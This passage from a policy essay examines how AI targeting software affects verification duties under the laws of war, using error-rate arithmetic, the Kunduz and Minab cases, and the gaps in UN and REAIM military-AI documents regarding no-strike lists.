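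This argument works well for Minab. Comparing a building with recent images and public maps was feasible under the old rules, and requiring it took no special duty for AI. The argument works less well when software changes the quality of the proposals officers review, because "the same verification" gives the same protection only if the software's proposals are at least as accurate as the analysts' were. Suppose that 2 percent of the targets analysts propose are wrong and that officers catch 80 percent of the errors. Wrong targets that pass review then make up 0.4 percent of all proposals. If 10 percent of the software's proposals are wrong, that share rises to 2 percent, and officers would have to catch 96 percent of the errors to bring it back to 0.4 percent.

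A commander can adjust for a less accurate tool only if they know its error rate, which someone has to measure before the war. Command responsibility does little to ensure this, because it holds commanders answerable for subordinates' crimes that the commanders knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. At Kunduz, possibly no single person knew enough to be guilty of a crime, and software spreads the knowledge further, among developers, data managers and officers.

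Wolf's position is therefore stronger, but it does not require a new treaty, because the existing duty to do everything feasible already covers testing the software and giving it current data. Armed forces still have to turn that duty into specific orders, as the Pentagon did for no-strike lists in 2023, and keep the staff to carry them out.

### The UN and REAIM talks

International talks have produced only general principles. The UN's long-running expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has the same gap as the Pentagon's directive, because its mandate covers only autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI, which affirms that international law applies and asks states for their views. Wolf cites the ICRC's April 2025 submission to the secretary-general, among other works, on the need to take precautions to verify.

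The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, cover military AI in general, including decision support. The documents from The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 call for human responsibility, testing and respect for the law, but are not binding. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign the declaration.

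Neither the General Assembly's 2024 resolution nor the Hague and Seoul documents mention no-strike lists or humanitarian notifications. A government could follow their wording and still use targeting software that never reads a list of protected sites.
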